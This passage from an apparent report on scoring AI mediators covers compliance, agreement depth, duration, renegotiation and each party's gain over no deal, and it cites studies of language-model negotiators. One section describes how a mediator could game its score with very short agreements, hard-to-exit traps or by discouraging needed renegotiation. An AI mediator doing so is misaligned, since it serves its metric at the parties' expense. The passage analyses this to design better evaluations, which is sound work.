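The argument over admitted liability is about case mix, meaning how hard or easy a mediator's disputes are. To adjust for it, the evaluator records the features of each case that might affect compliance, groups similar cases, and works out how often parties in each group usually comply. These rates give an expected compliance rate for each mediator's mix of cases. The Ontario calculation made the same kind of adjustment, with adjudicated cases as the standard. A mediator with 80% compliance on cases where 60% is normal has done better than one with 90% on cases where 95% is normal. When there are too many features to group cases by hand, a statistical model can estimate the expected rate.

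In the Maine data, defendants were more likely to pay a judgment in full after failed mediation (61.1%) than after no mediation (44.5%), but most of that gap reflects who the defendants were. Businesses, landlords, professionals, and government agencies pay more reliably than individuals, and they made up 72% of defendants in the failed-mediation group, against 36% in the other group. If each group had been split evenly between such defendants and individuals, the rates would have been about 55% and 48%. With only 36 failed mediations, the remaining difference is weak evidence that an unsuccessful attempt helps.

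The evaluator should adjust only for features that were in place before the mediator started work, such as the amount claimed, the type of defendant, and whether the defendant admitted owing anything. The mediator partly determines the size of the settlement and the payment schedule. McEwen and Maiman held both constant, along with 15 other factors, and still found that adjudication made a defendant about 11 percentage points less likely to pay anything. That is a reasonable way to test whether consent has an effect beyond the terms, but scoring mediators this way would deny them credit for arranging a schedule that the defendant could manage.

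Even features from before the mediation can be hard to record. When Wissler interviewed both parties afterwards, they agreed on how much the defendant had admitted in only 67% of cases. Asking each side in writing before the mediation begins would be better.

Parties sort themselves a second time when they decide whether to settle, and a court can't prevent this by assigning them to mediators at random. If only the most cooperative people settle, mediated settlements will have a good record whatever the mediator does. One remedy is to count every case the mediator received, including those that later went to a judge. In the 1984 analysis of Maine cases, defendants paid in full in 76% of all mediated cases, against 44.5% of those that never went to mediation. In Wissler's courts, the corresponding figures were about 66% and 60%. Mediation keeps most of its advantage in Maine by this measure,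 so some parties' willingness to settle can't fully explain the advantage there.

### Agreements that ask for little

Case-mix adjustment accounts for differences between disputes but not between promises, so a mediator could get excellent compliance by helping the parties promise things they were going to do anyway.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this objection about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were responding to scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who argued that states generally comply with treaties even though they are rarely punished for violations. The Chayeses attributed most violations to ambiguous treaties, governments' lack of capacity to carry them out, or changes in social or economic conditions, rather than to deliberate choice. They therefore favored better dispute resolution, technical and financial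 help, and more openness about what each state is doing as the best remedies.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but explain it differently. They compare treaties to school orchestras. If a district cuts rehearsals by 75% and its orchestra still makes few mistakes at concerts, rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating treaties they expect to break.

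Compliance with a treaty is hard to interpret without knowing the treaty's depth, just as a musical performance is hard to judge without knowing the difficulty of the piece. Downs and colleagues measure depth by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that caps pollution at the level states were already heading for has no depth, so perfect compliance with it achieves nothing.

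A simple model of trade shows why deep agreements need more enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain from cutting their tariffs together, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other kept its word. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In this example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

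Some arms treaties fit this account. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The second, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Neither agreement required the two countries to change their plans much. By contrast, when governments negotiated deeper cuts in trade barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also made it easier to punish violations through the new World Trade Organization.

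There are also exceptions. In the late Cold War and just after it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles in Europe and to cut other nuclear arsenals steeply, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so these treaties may have been less of a departure than they seem. They may be right, but their reply depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaties. Almost any treaty looks shallow if we assume the parties were about to change course anyway.

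Downs and colleagues suggest basing this guess on either the situation at signing or the trend before it. Suppose a developer already gives outside testers 20 days with each new model, and the agreement requires 30. Compared with the situation at signing, the depth is 10 days. But if the developer had been adding five days every year, it would have reached 30 within two years without any agreement. The evaluator should record both estimates, because an agreement that looks ambitious under one can look empty under the other.

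When an agreement breaks down, Chayes and Chayes's view would suggest that the mediator should have written clearer terms or arranged help for a party that lacked money or staff, while Downs and colleagues' view would suggest that the mediator should have asked what would happen to a party that cheated. An evaluator who records the cause of each failure and any penalties in the agreement can find out which problem is more common in the cases at hand, without assuming that one side is right about every kind of dispute.

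### Giving costly promises more weight

The agreement between the two AI developers shows how easy promises can distort a score. Suppose one developer names a contact person, publishes the statement and attends the meeting, then releases a model without letting the testers see it. It has kept three of its four obligations, so its compliance is 75%, even though it broke the only one that would have been hard to keep.

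The evaluator can correct for this by giving each obligation a weight, w, and a credit, c, between 0 (broken) and 1 (fully kept):

compliance = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If the three easy obligations have a weight of 1 each and access for testers has a weight of 7, a developer that meets only the easy ones scores 3/10, or 30%. A developer that gives testers full access but neglects the other three scores 70%, compared with only 25% if all four obligations counted equally.

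The parties are best placed to set the weights because they know what they wanted from the agreement. Each could privately divide 100 points among the obligations the other side owes it, much as the sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment divided points among the issues in their dispute. An independent evaluator should then compare the weights with an estimate of depth and question any large weight on something the other side was already doing. The mediator and its developer should have no say in the weights, for the same reason they shouldn't check compliance.

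The weights need to be set before signing because everyone's incentives change once someone breaks a promise. The developer that shut out the testers would call the testers' access a technicality, while its rival would call it the whole point of the agreement, and both might be sincere. A party can also change its mind for good reasons, such as learning that a risk is greater than it thought, and the evaluator can then record a second set of weights alongside the original.

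Weights solve only part of the problem, because they compare obligations only within the same agreement. If the mediator had left out access for testers, the developer would have kept all three of its remaining obligations and scored 100% instead of 30% for exactly the same conduct. The evaluator should therefore report depth alongside compliance.

Depth measures how much an agreement demands of the parties, not whether it leaves them better off. An agreement that requires a company to destroy useful equipment is deep, but it may do nobody any good.

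### Terms too vague to break

A party can also get a high compliance score if nobody can show that it broke the agreement. McEwen and Maiman contrast a promise to pay $100 within two weeks with a promise never to insult a neighbor again. Someone who breaks the second can say the remark wasn't an insult, and may well believe it. Treaties have the same problem. According to Downs and colleagues, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s restricted fortifications on certain Japanese-held territories without defining "fortification" or "naval base", which made it harder to say when Japan had violated it.

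Before the parties sign, the evaluator can look for vague terms by asking two people to independently write a test for each obligation. If one thinks "reasonable access" means a week with the model and the other thinks it means a month, the parties may disagree too. The mediator can then ask the parties to choose a number. If they can't agree on one, they can name someone to decide later whether the access was reasonable.

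Some terms will stay vague, occasionally because the parties prefer it. Two governments may be able to agree to "restraint" but not to a definition of it, and the promise may still do some good. The evaluator shouldn't count such a term as kept just because nobody can prove a violation. Giving a range is more accurate. If the parties have kept obligations worth 50 points, broken obligations worth 20, and made untestable promises worth 30, compliance is between 50% and 80%. When a developer needs a single number for training, the lower figure is safer because it gives the mediator no credit for a promise until someone can check it.

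This would push AI mediators toward specific terms, and the evidence that specific terms improve compliance is mixed. In Maine, defendants were more likely to pay something when the settlement or judgment said how and when they should pay, even after McEwen and Maiman controlled for other differences. But Pruitt and colleagues found no link between clear terms and long-term success in community mediation. Clear terms may matter more for debts than for relations between neighbors, where a detailed list of rules could give people more to argue about. A developer could check whether agreements with more specific terms also do better on outcomes that don't depend on the wording, such as whether the parties are still willing to deal with each other.

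## Scoring duration and renegotiation

Duration is harder to measure than compliance because many of the agreements an evaluator wants to compare are still in force. The parties may also have changed the terms since signing, sometimes to keep the agreement working and sometimes because one side is exploiting the other.

### When an agreement starts and ends

Scorers should measure an agreement's duration from signing. If they measured it from the date the agreement took legal effect, an agreement that a parliament refused to ratify would never enter the data, and the mediator's record would omit some of its earliest failures.

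An agreement can end through breach, exit, lapse, or replacement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses how states might leave an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, and reviews the exit terms of older treaties. Some of those treaties make good test cases for an evaluator's scoring rules.

| How the agreement ends | Example | Does it count as a failure? |
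|---|---|---|
| Breach: a party stops performing | An AI developer shuts outside testers out for good | Yes |
| Exit: a party gives notice and leaves | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 | Yes, unless the agreement had already done its job |
| Lapse: the term runs out | New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired after a five-year extension | Only if the parties still needed it |
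| Replacement: a new agreement takes over | New START superseded the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | No; the evaluator follows the new agreement as a continuation |

Parties can stop observing an agreement well before it legally ends. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired. A duration score should count only the time during which the parties observe the agreement, so the count for New START should end at the suspension.

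Some endings fit two rows. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members don't recognize the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation. The evaluator doesn't have to decide between a breach and a premature exit, because both are failures.

Researchers who study civil wars usually measure the time until violence resumes, according to Kane (2019) in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*. Peace can last for years while the parties ignore half the agreement's clauses, so anyone scoring a peace mediator should record both how long the peace lasted and how long the agreement did.

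### Estimating survival while agreements are still running

An agreement still in force when the data end is a censored case. The evaluator might know that it has lasted 14 months but can't know its full duration. Averaging only the agreements that have ended would understate how long agreements last, because in a young set of cases those are the ones that failed quickly.

The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which takes one period at a time and uses only the agreements that the evaluator could observe in that period. If n agreements are under observation in a year and d of them fail, the share that survives the year is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated survival up to any point:

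survival after t years = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

A hypothetical mediator has ten agreements. Two fail in the first year. Three of the other eight are only a year old, so their second-year outcomes are not yet known. Of the remaining five, one fails in its second year.

| Year | Under observation | Failed | Share surviving the year | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
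| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |

The survival rate should count the three young agreements for the first year they got through, but not for the year they haven't been through. A rate of 70%, based on the seven of ten agreements still in force, counts them as having survived both. Dropping them leaves four survivors out of seven, or 57%, which ignores their first year.

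The same difficulty affects simple pass-or-fail tests. Kane cites a 2012 study of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, of which 58% ended violence for at least five years. By 2012, an agreement signed in 2010 could have failed a five-year test but couldn't have passed it, so a figure like this depends on how the researchers handled recent cases.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the censored agreements face the same risks as the ones still under observation. That is doubtful for AI mediators, because the youngest agreements probably come from the newest version of the model. The evaluator can check how much the assumption matters by calculating survival in the two extreme cases. If all three young agreements fail in their second year, survival is 40%, and if none does, it is 70%. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate of 64% is very rough because there are so few cases.

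Beardsley argues that a mediator's influence can fade after signing, so reporting agreement survival for every year is better than reporting it for a single date.

### Latin American concessions

A concession is a contract that gives a private company the right to run a public service, such as a toll road or a water network, often for 15 to 30 years. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) analyzed about 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. The parties renegotiated 54.7% of the transport concessions, after an average of 3.1 years, and 74.4% of the water and sanitation concessions, after an average of 1.6 years.

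These figures vary between sources. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014), in *Renegotiations*, quote Guasch's transport figure as 54.4%. Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014), in *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts*, update the shares to 78% in transport and 87% in water, with the first changes coming about a year after the award.

Guasch accepts that some renegotiation is useful, since no contract can cover everything that might happen in 30 years. But he attributes much of the renegotiation he found to opportunism. A company that needs $10 million a year from a road to earn a normal return might offer tolls that would bring in only $7 million. It wins the auction because nobody else can match the offer. Once its rivals have gone and the government depends on it, the company says it can't continue without higher tolls. The auction may therefore select the company that is best at renegotiating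 rather than the one that could run the road at the lowest cost.

The results of the renegotiations fit this account. Companies made the request in 61% of cases, governments in 26%, and both together in the rest. Prices went up in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and down in 19%, and in 69% the company was allowed to delay promised investments. None of this proves a motive, because a company hit by a currency collapse would ask for the same things. The speed of the renegotiations is stronger evidence, because although large shocks happen, it would be surprising if they accounted for most of the changes to contracts that were only a year or two old.

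A low renegotiation rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of the concessions that governments had awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8% of those negotiated directly with one company. Guasch argues that the companies that negotiated directly had already got such good terms that they had little reason to ask for more. Similarly, an AI mediator might have a very low renegotiation rate because it regularly lets the stronger party have everything it wants in the original agreement.

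Checking only whether contracts survived would have missed the problem. Guasch cites 2,485 private infrastructure projects worldwide from 1990 to 2001, of which only 48 were cancelled. He suspects that was too few, because governments that feared the embarrassment of a failed project gave in to demands they should have refused.

Governments sometimes ask for renegotiation too. In data that Guasch and colleagues reproduce on road concessions in Chile, the government led 84% of the 60 renegotiations, most often to add works that the contract hadn't included. They suggest that renegotiation may let governments expand projects without seeking parliament's approval. If so, both parties may be content while taxpayers bear the cost.

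The same data show why an evaluator should count renegotiations per year in force. Among the contracts that changed, those in Peru had changed 4.8 times on average and those in Chile 3.3 times. The gap is wider per year, at 0.9 renegotiations in Peru and 0.2 in Chile, because the concessions in Peru were 4.6 years old on average, compared with 12.5 years in Chile.

### Custody arrangements over twelve years

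The randomized custody study described earlier suggests the opposite. *Child custody mediation and litigation* reports that parents who had mediated changed their arrangements an average of 1.4 times over twelve years, compared with 0.3 times for parents who had litigated. An evaluator who counted every change as a failure would conclude that mediation had done nearly five times worse.

Yet the parents who had mediated were more satisfied, especially the fathers. The researchers concluded that most of the changes apparently reflected cooperation and flexibility. This makes sense, because a schedule that suits a child of three won't suit the same child at twelve. Parents who can talk to each other will adjust it, while those who can't may keep an outdated schedule to avoid another fight.

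Emery (2012), who led the study, adds in his workshop slides, *Child Custody Mediation*, that the mediated and litigated agreements started out similar, with no difference in child support or in the number of days the children spent with each parent. So a worse starting point probably doesn't explain why the mediated agreements changed more. He describes a parenting plan as a "living agreement" and asks whether one change in about twelve years isn't simply normal.

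However, the original trial had only 71 families, and the researchers inferred the reasons for the changes. Frequent changes may also be a bad sign. The children's mental health was slightly better in the mediation group, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers removed the few families with four or more changes. Because they removed these families after seeing the results, the finding is weak evidence, and it is mainly a reason to look more closely at agreements that change often.

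Parents have to deal with each other for years, and neither can sell the arrangement to a higher bidder. A concession contract involves large investments that one side can use as leverage once the other depends on them. Agreements between AI developers could resemble either a parenting agreement or a concession contract, so the evaluator has to examine each change individually.

### Classifying a change

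The evaluator should first check whether the contract provided for the change. If tolls rise with inflation under a formula in the contract, the parties are carrying out the agreement, and both editions of Guasch's work do not count such adjustments as renegotiations. For any other change, the evaluator needs to know who asked for it, whether circumstances had changed, and whether both parties gained.

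| Type of change | How to recognize it | Effect on the duration score |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled adjustment | The contract states what triggers the change and how large it will be | None; the clock keeps running |
| Repair | Both parties gain, or the party that bears the cost proposed the change freely, or circumstances changed and the new terms only restore the original balance | None; the clock keeps running |
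| Exploitation | One party gains at the other's expense, and no change in circumstances justifies it | The agreement counts as failed on that date |
| Unclear | The evidence is missing or the evaluators disagree | The evaluator reports the score both ways |

Which party asked for a change is weak evidence by itself, since the party with a problem usually speaks first, but it is more informative when combined with the timing. In the earlier example of two AI developers, one promised outside testers 30 days with each new model. If it asks to reduce this to 20 days because the testers now have a faster method, that is probably a repair. If it asks a week after its rival has handed over a model for testing, the evaluator should be suspicious.

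A change in circumstances should justify relief only if the party asking for it hadn't agreed to bear that risk. Engel and colleagues mention that three of four highway concessions that France awarded in the early 1970s went bankrupt after the oil shock of 1973, and that the government bailed them out. The companies weren't to blame for the oil shock, but if they had accepted the risk that traffic would fall and priced it into their bids, the bailout paid them for that risk a second time.

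International law has a strict version of this test. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Requiring all three is too strict for deciding whether a schedule may change, but they are the right things to ask about.

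To judge whether both parties gained, the evaluator should compare the new terms with what both would have had if they had kept the old ones, unless keeping them had really become impossible. Suppose a water company threatens to walk away unless the city pays 20% more, and the city agrees because replacing the company would cost even more. Both sides are better off than if the company had left, but the city is worse off than under the old terms. If the evaluator compared the new terms with the company leaving, every successful threat would count as a repair.

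Guasch and colleagues recommend a financial version of this comparison, in which any change should have a net present value of zero. Net present value is the total of all future gains and losses, with later ones counting for less. If a company may postpone a $50 million investment by two years and its cost of capital is 10% a year, the delay is worth

50 − 50 / 1.1² ≈ $8.7 million

so the company should give back $8.7 million, perhaps through lower tolls. The rule suits a public contract because it removes the reward for asking. It is too restrictive for mediation in general, where a change that leaves both parties better off is welcome.

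A renegotiation can also benefit both parties at the expense of outsiders. On average, the renegotiations Guasch studied left the users of roads and water worse off. Two AI developers might agree to cut testing from 30 days to five, even though the testing was meant to protect the public. When an agreement exists partly to benefit outsiders, the evaluator should also check whether the renegotiation hurt them.

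The classification can greatly affect the score. If a second-year change to one of the four survivors among the ten agreements above were classified as exploitative, two of the five agreements under observation that year would count as failures instead of one. Estimated survival would fall from 64% to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. So whoever classifies the changes should be as independent as whoever checks compliance, and shouldn't know which mediator handled the case.

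### Agreements that are meant to end

Parties don't always want an agreement to last a long time. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) examines a random sample of international agreements and finds that the typical one has a fixed term. More than 80% of economic agreements do, and just over half of environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) explains fixed terms as a form of insurance, because governments can't foresee how an agreement will turn out and may refuse to sign if they could be stuck with a bad one. The theory predicts more fixed terms when the future is more uncertain and governments are more averse to risk, and fewer when fixed terms are costly.

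*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate is also an important influence on an agreement's duration. So a fixed term doesn't necessarily show that the parties were worried about the future.

Exit clauses provide similar insurance. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarizes the theory that states are more willing to join an agreement if they know they can leave when others do or when conditions change. A long notice period also protects the remaining members from sudden, opportunistic departures.

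Finke's proposal for AI combines several of these devices. The agreement would limit computing power for five years while a new organization proposed conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is so short because the fastest construction of a large data center so far took about four months, and members would need to be able to respond in time if a state outside the agreement began to catch up.

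A mediator scored on how many years an agreement stays in force would have a reason to argue for a permanent limit on AI development. But if the parties learned to develop AI safely in five years, a permanent limit would deny them the benefits for no good reason. Finke distinguishes between ending an agreement because it has achieved its purpose and leaving before it has. The evaluator can apply the same distinction to every exit and lapse, provided the parties write down the agreement's purpose when they sign.

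An agreement can reach its end date without meeting its purpose. Finke rates a fixed term as easy to verify but inaccurate, because five years can pass without any progress on safety. A condition based on progress would be more accurate but harder to verify. An evaluator could use the date to decide when to check, then ask independent experts whether the risk had fallen.

For agreements with a fixed term, it helps to report both how many years the agreement lasted and what share of its term that was. A five-year arms control agreement that lasts its full term scores 100%, while a twenty-year one that collapses after eight years scores 40%. Neither number is enough alone, because the second agreement collapsed early, but its eight years may still be worth more than the first agreement's five.

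### How a mediator could game the measure

The easiest way for a mediator to game the score is to write very short agreements. If the evaluator treats every lapse as a censored case, a mediator that only produces three-month agreements could have a survival rate of 100% even though the parties keep returning to the same dispute. Counting every lapse as a failure would be no better, because it would penalize agreements that were meant to be short, such as a ceasefire for evacuating the wounded.

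The evaluator can avoid both problems by tracking the dispute as well as the agreement. It should treat a chain of renewals as one agreement and check on a fixed date, such as five years after signing, whether the dispute has come back. It also helps to ask each party privately, before the mediator drafts anything, how long it needs the agreement to last. If the parties asked for ten years and the mediator secured a six-month truce, it shouldn't receive full marks for duration, even if that was the best it could do.

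A mediator could also make agreements last by making them hard to leave, with large penalties or a notice period of several years. This can be legitimate. Kane describes research by Virginia Fortna on 48 ceasefires between states, which found that peace lasted longer when the agreement raised the cost of attacking. But the same clause can trap a party in a bad deal. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts high exit costs. Finke adds that a party with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate the agreement instead.

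One way to detect a trap is to ask each party every year, in confidence, whether it would sign the same agreement again. If nine out of ten agreements are still in force but both parties would sign again in only four, exit costs may be a large part of why the agreements last. A "no" can be misleading, though, because a party that has already received its payment has little reason to want the rest of the deal.

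If renegotiation lowers the score, a mediator may learn to prevent changes that the parties need. It could leave out review clauses or tell the parties that reopening the terms would be bad faith. Guasch and colleagues recommend a freeze of three to five years in which governments refuse nearly all requests to renegotiate, and report that Colombia and Peru have introduced one. A freeze discourages companies from making offers they don't intend to keep, but it also delays needed changes. It would also make any renegotiation rate measured in the third year misleadingly low.

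If a contract allows the parties to "adjust the terms as needed," the mediator can claim that it foresaw every later change. Concession contracts had a similarly broad clause entitling the company to a fair return on its investment, and companies regularly cited it when they asked for better terms. Guasch and colleagues report that Chile and Peru have stopped using it. The evaluator should therefore treat a change as foreseen only if the clause specifies both the trigger and the size of the adjustment. A promise to meet and talk is still useful, but any resulting changes need the same scrutiny as others.

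An evaluator can check whether a mediator discourages necessary changes by looking for agreements whose terms stayed the same after circumstances clearly changed. For example, if a drought has halved a river's flow and two regions are still bound to divide the old volume, the lack of renegotiation is a bad sign.

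## Comparing each party's result with no deal

An agreement can score perfectly on compliance and duration and still leave a party worse off than if it had refused to sign. Suppose a small AI developer settles a patent dispute with a larger rival for $2 million a year over five years and makes every payment on time. It pays $10 million in total. Refusing to settle would have cost it about $5 million on average, because defending the case would have cost $3 million and there was a 10% chance of losing and paying another $20 million.

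The developer keeps paying because breaking the agreement, once signed, would cost more than honoring it. Its compliance therefore doesn't show that it did better by signing than it would have by refusing. It may never learn how strong its case was, so it might even say every year that it would sign again.

### Scoring each party separately

The measure for each party is

gain = result under the agreement − no-deal outcome

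A party's result is what it received, so a claimant who was promised $3,000 in the agreement but collected only $1,200 has a result of $1,200. In the patent dispute, the small developer's gain is −$10 million − (−$5 million) = −$5 million.

The evaluator should report this number for each party, because adding the gains together can hide a loser. Suppose a mediator could steer two AI developers toward either of two agreements about sharing information:

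| Outcome | Developer A's gain | Developer B's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all test results | +40 | −10 | +30 |
| Share reports of serious incidents only | +12 | +10 | +22 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mediator scored on the sum would favor sharing all test results, even though B would do better to refuse. The sum is still informative if the gains are in millions of dollars, because A could pay B $22 million for sharing everything, which would leave A $18 million and B $12 million better off than under the narrower agreement. But unless A makes that payment, the mediator gets credit for a benefit that B never receives. If the gains are in points that each party assigned privately, adding them makes little sense, since a point may be worth far more to one party than to the other.

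A sum also can't show how the parties divided the gain. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), pairs of negotiators bargained over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Any price in that range produces a total gain of $10,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, which gave each side $5,000. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both roles, the median price was $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 and the seller nothing.

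No deal scores zero because a party that doesn't sign gets its no-deal outcome. Hale and Gratch also recorded walk-aways as zero, but on a scale where zero was the lowest possible score. Here, a harmful agreement scores below zero, so a mediator scores higher by letting the talks fail. If the evaluator deducted 15 points for every failure to agree, the mediator would have a reason to talk B into the agreement that leaves B 10 points worse off.

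Failed talks can do harm, for example by delaying a trial or exposing a trade secret. The evaluator should subtract such harm whether or not the parties sign, so that a mediator has some reason to stop when agreement is hopeless.

### What language models accept

Some of the clearest evidence that parties can sign deals without gaining from them comes from language models that negotiate without a mediator. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) built a negotiation game called TASMAN. Five parties, including a delivery company, a city transport department and a couriers' guild, negotiate over five issues with four options each, for 1,024 possible packages. Each party has private scores for the options, with a maximum total of 100 points, and a threshold, the number of points it receives if no deal passes. One party is a saboteur that secretly wants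 the talks to fail. Two of the four honest parties have instructions to bargain hard.

A package passes if four of the five parties accept it, and the parties have 15 rounds to find one. Every game had 8 to 10 packages that met the thresholds of all four honest parties. The researchers ran 200 games with each of six model settings, some of which let the model reason before answering.

| Model | Games ending in agreement | Invalid agreements | Honest parties' average gain |
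|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 4.82 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 17.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 7.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 8.56 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 7.84 |

An agreement is invalid if a party accepted less than its threshold. The invalid percentages seem to be shares of agreements rather than of all games. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached 199 agreements, and 135 invalid ones would be 67.8%, a figure that no whole number of games out of 200 gives. With reasoning, it reached 191 agreements, and 28 invalid ones would be 14.7%.

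GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate and the lowest average gain. Grok with reasoning reached fewer than half as many agreements, yet its honest parties gained more on average, even though every failed game counted as zero. About two thirds of GPT-5.4-Mini's agreements left at least one party below the threshold, but its average gain was still positive, so the average hid the losers just as a sum would. The count of invalid agreements may also miss some losers. If the saboteur votes yes to look cooperative, the others can outvote an honest party and leave it with a bad deal it never accepted.

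Grok's caution also lost the honest parties points. Its agreements were worth about 19 points to each honest party on average (7.84 / 0.415), and all of its failed games contained packages that the honest parties could have accepted. In such cases, more agreement can leave them better off. In another set of games with only one hard bargainer, the researchers gave Grok running scores of how trustworthy each party had been and advice on using them. In the best version, agreement rose from 45.5% to 68.5% and the average gain from 5.87 to 8.52.

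Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similar problem in simulated business contracts, mostly with weaker models. A buyer and a seller negotiated the number of units and the payment, and both had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. With the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. But Liang and Xu set both parties' no-deal outcomes at zero, so a contract that earned the seller one dollar counted as acceptable, even though a seller with another customer waiting would need to earn more than that.

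*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that measures how often a model makes a deal separately from how much it gets. The model bargains over a single price with a programmed opponent, as either buyer or seller. Fixed formulas set the opponent's offers based on its price limit, urgency and aggressiveness, and another language model only puts those offers into words. The tested model can't see the opponent's limit, but the evaluator can, and so knows exactly how much there was to gain.

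The researchers put 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. In the rest, they divided the model's gain by the distance between the two limits and counted no deal as zero. The average is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share the model took when it reached a deal:

| Negotiator | Agreement rate when a deal was possible | Share taken per agreement | Average share, with no deal as zero |
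|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Simple rule: concede 30% each time | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

With each offer, the simple rule gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit. It matched the best model's agreement rate without any understanding of the negotiation, so a 99.9% agreement rate is poor evidence of skill.

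When no deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models never signed one, and the other did so in about one negotiation in 600. GPT-5.4-Mini did much worse in TASMAN. A likely reason is that comparing one price with one limit is easier than adding up the value of five issues, but the two studies also used different models. In all three studies, the models received exact thresholds or a formula for their profits. People in real disputes often don't know what they would get without a deal, so they may find it harder to recognize a bad deal.

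TERMS-Bench scores only one side, and in a negotiation over a single price, whatever one side gains the other loses. A mediator trained to maximize one party's share would become that party's advocate. But TERMS-Bench also separates cases where a deal is possible from cases where it isn't. That separation is useful for scoring mediators too, because signing more often is good only when a deal is possible.

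### Estimating the no-deal outcome

Once parties sign, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had refused. The evaluator has to estimate it and can draw on four main sources.

The cheapest method is to ask each party in private, before the talks, what it expects to happen without an agreement. Each party knows its own finances and plans best, but people in disputes are often too optimistic, even when they are honest. In the earlier example of two sides who might fight over a prize worth 100, their expectations added up to 110, but fighting would have left only 80 to share. An evaluator who compared those two totals would know that the expectations were too high by 30 combined, but not which side was more mistaken.

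An independent valuer, such as a retired judge, has less reason to be optimistic, but legal cases are still hard to predict. Suppose a claimant wants $10,000, a trial would cost her $500, and the valuer puts her chance of winning between 10% and 35%. Her expected result with no deal is between $500 and $3,000. If she settles for $2,000, she could be anywhere from $1,000 worse off to $1,500 better off than with no deal, and the evaluator should report that range instead of choosing a number in the middle.

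The valuer should also consider whether the plaintiff would collect the money, since many defendants in Maine had still paid nothing months after a judgment. Counting a judgment at its full amount would make settlements look worse than they were.

A third approach is to look at how similar disputes turned out without a mediator. This uses real results instead of predictions, but the disputes may differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how much the defendant admitted owing. Some of the unmediated parties will have settled on their own. If evaluators include them, they are measuring results without a mediator, which may be much better than results without a deal. Leaving them out creates a different bias, because the remaining disputes are probably harder to settle.

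Random assignment, which Emery's custody study used, makes the groups comparable, but it measures the effect of sending people to mediation, not the effect of signing an agreement. It also gives only an average, so it can't identify which people ended up worse off. If mediation leaves half the claimants $2,000 better off and the other half $1,000 worse off, the average gain is $500.

Statements and valuations are therefore better for judging a single agreement, while comparison groups are better for finding errors that affect many agreements. Suppose claimants say before the talks that they expect $4,000 from going to court, but similar claimants whom the court randomly sent to trial receive only $2,500 on average. The statements are then about $1,500 too high on average, and the evaluator can correct the mediator's overall score. That doesn't justify subtracting $1,500 from every claimant's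 statement, because some claimants may have been right.

### When a party misstates its alternative

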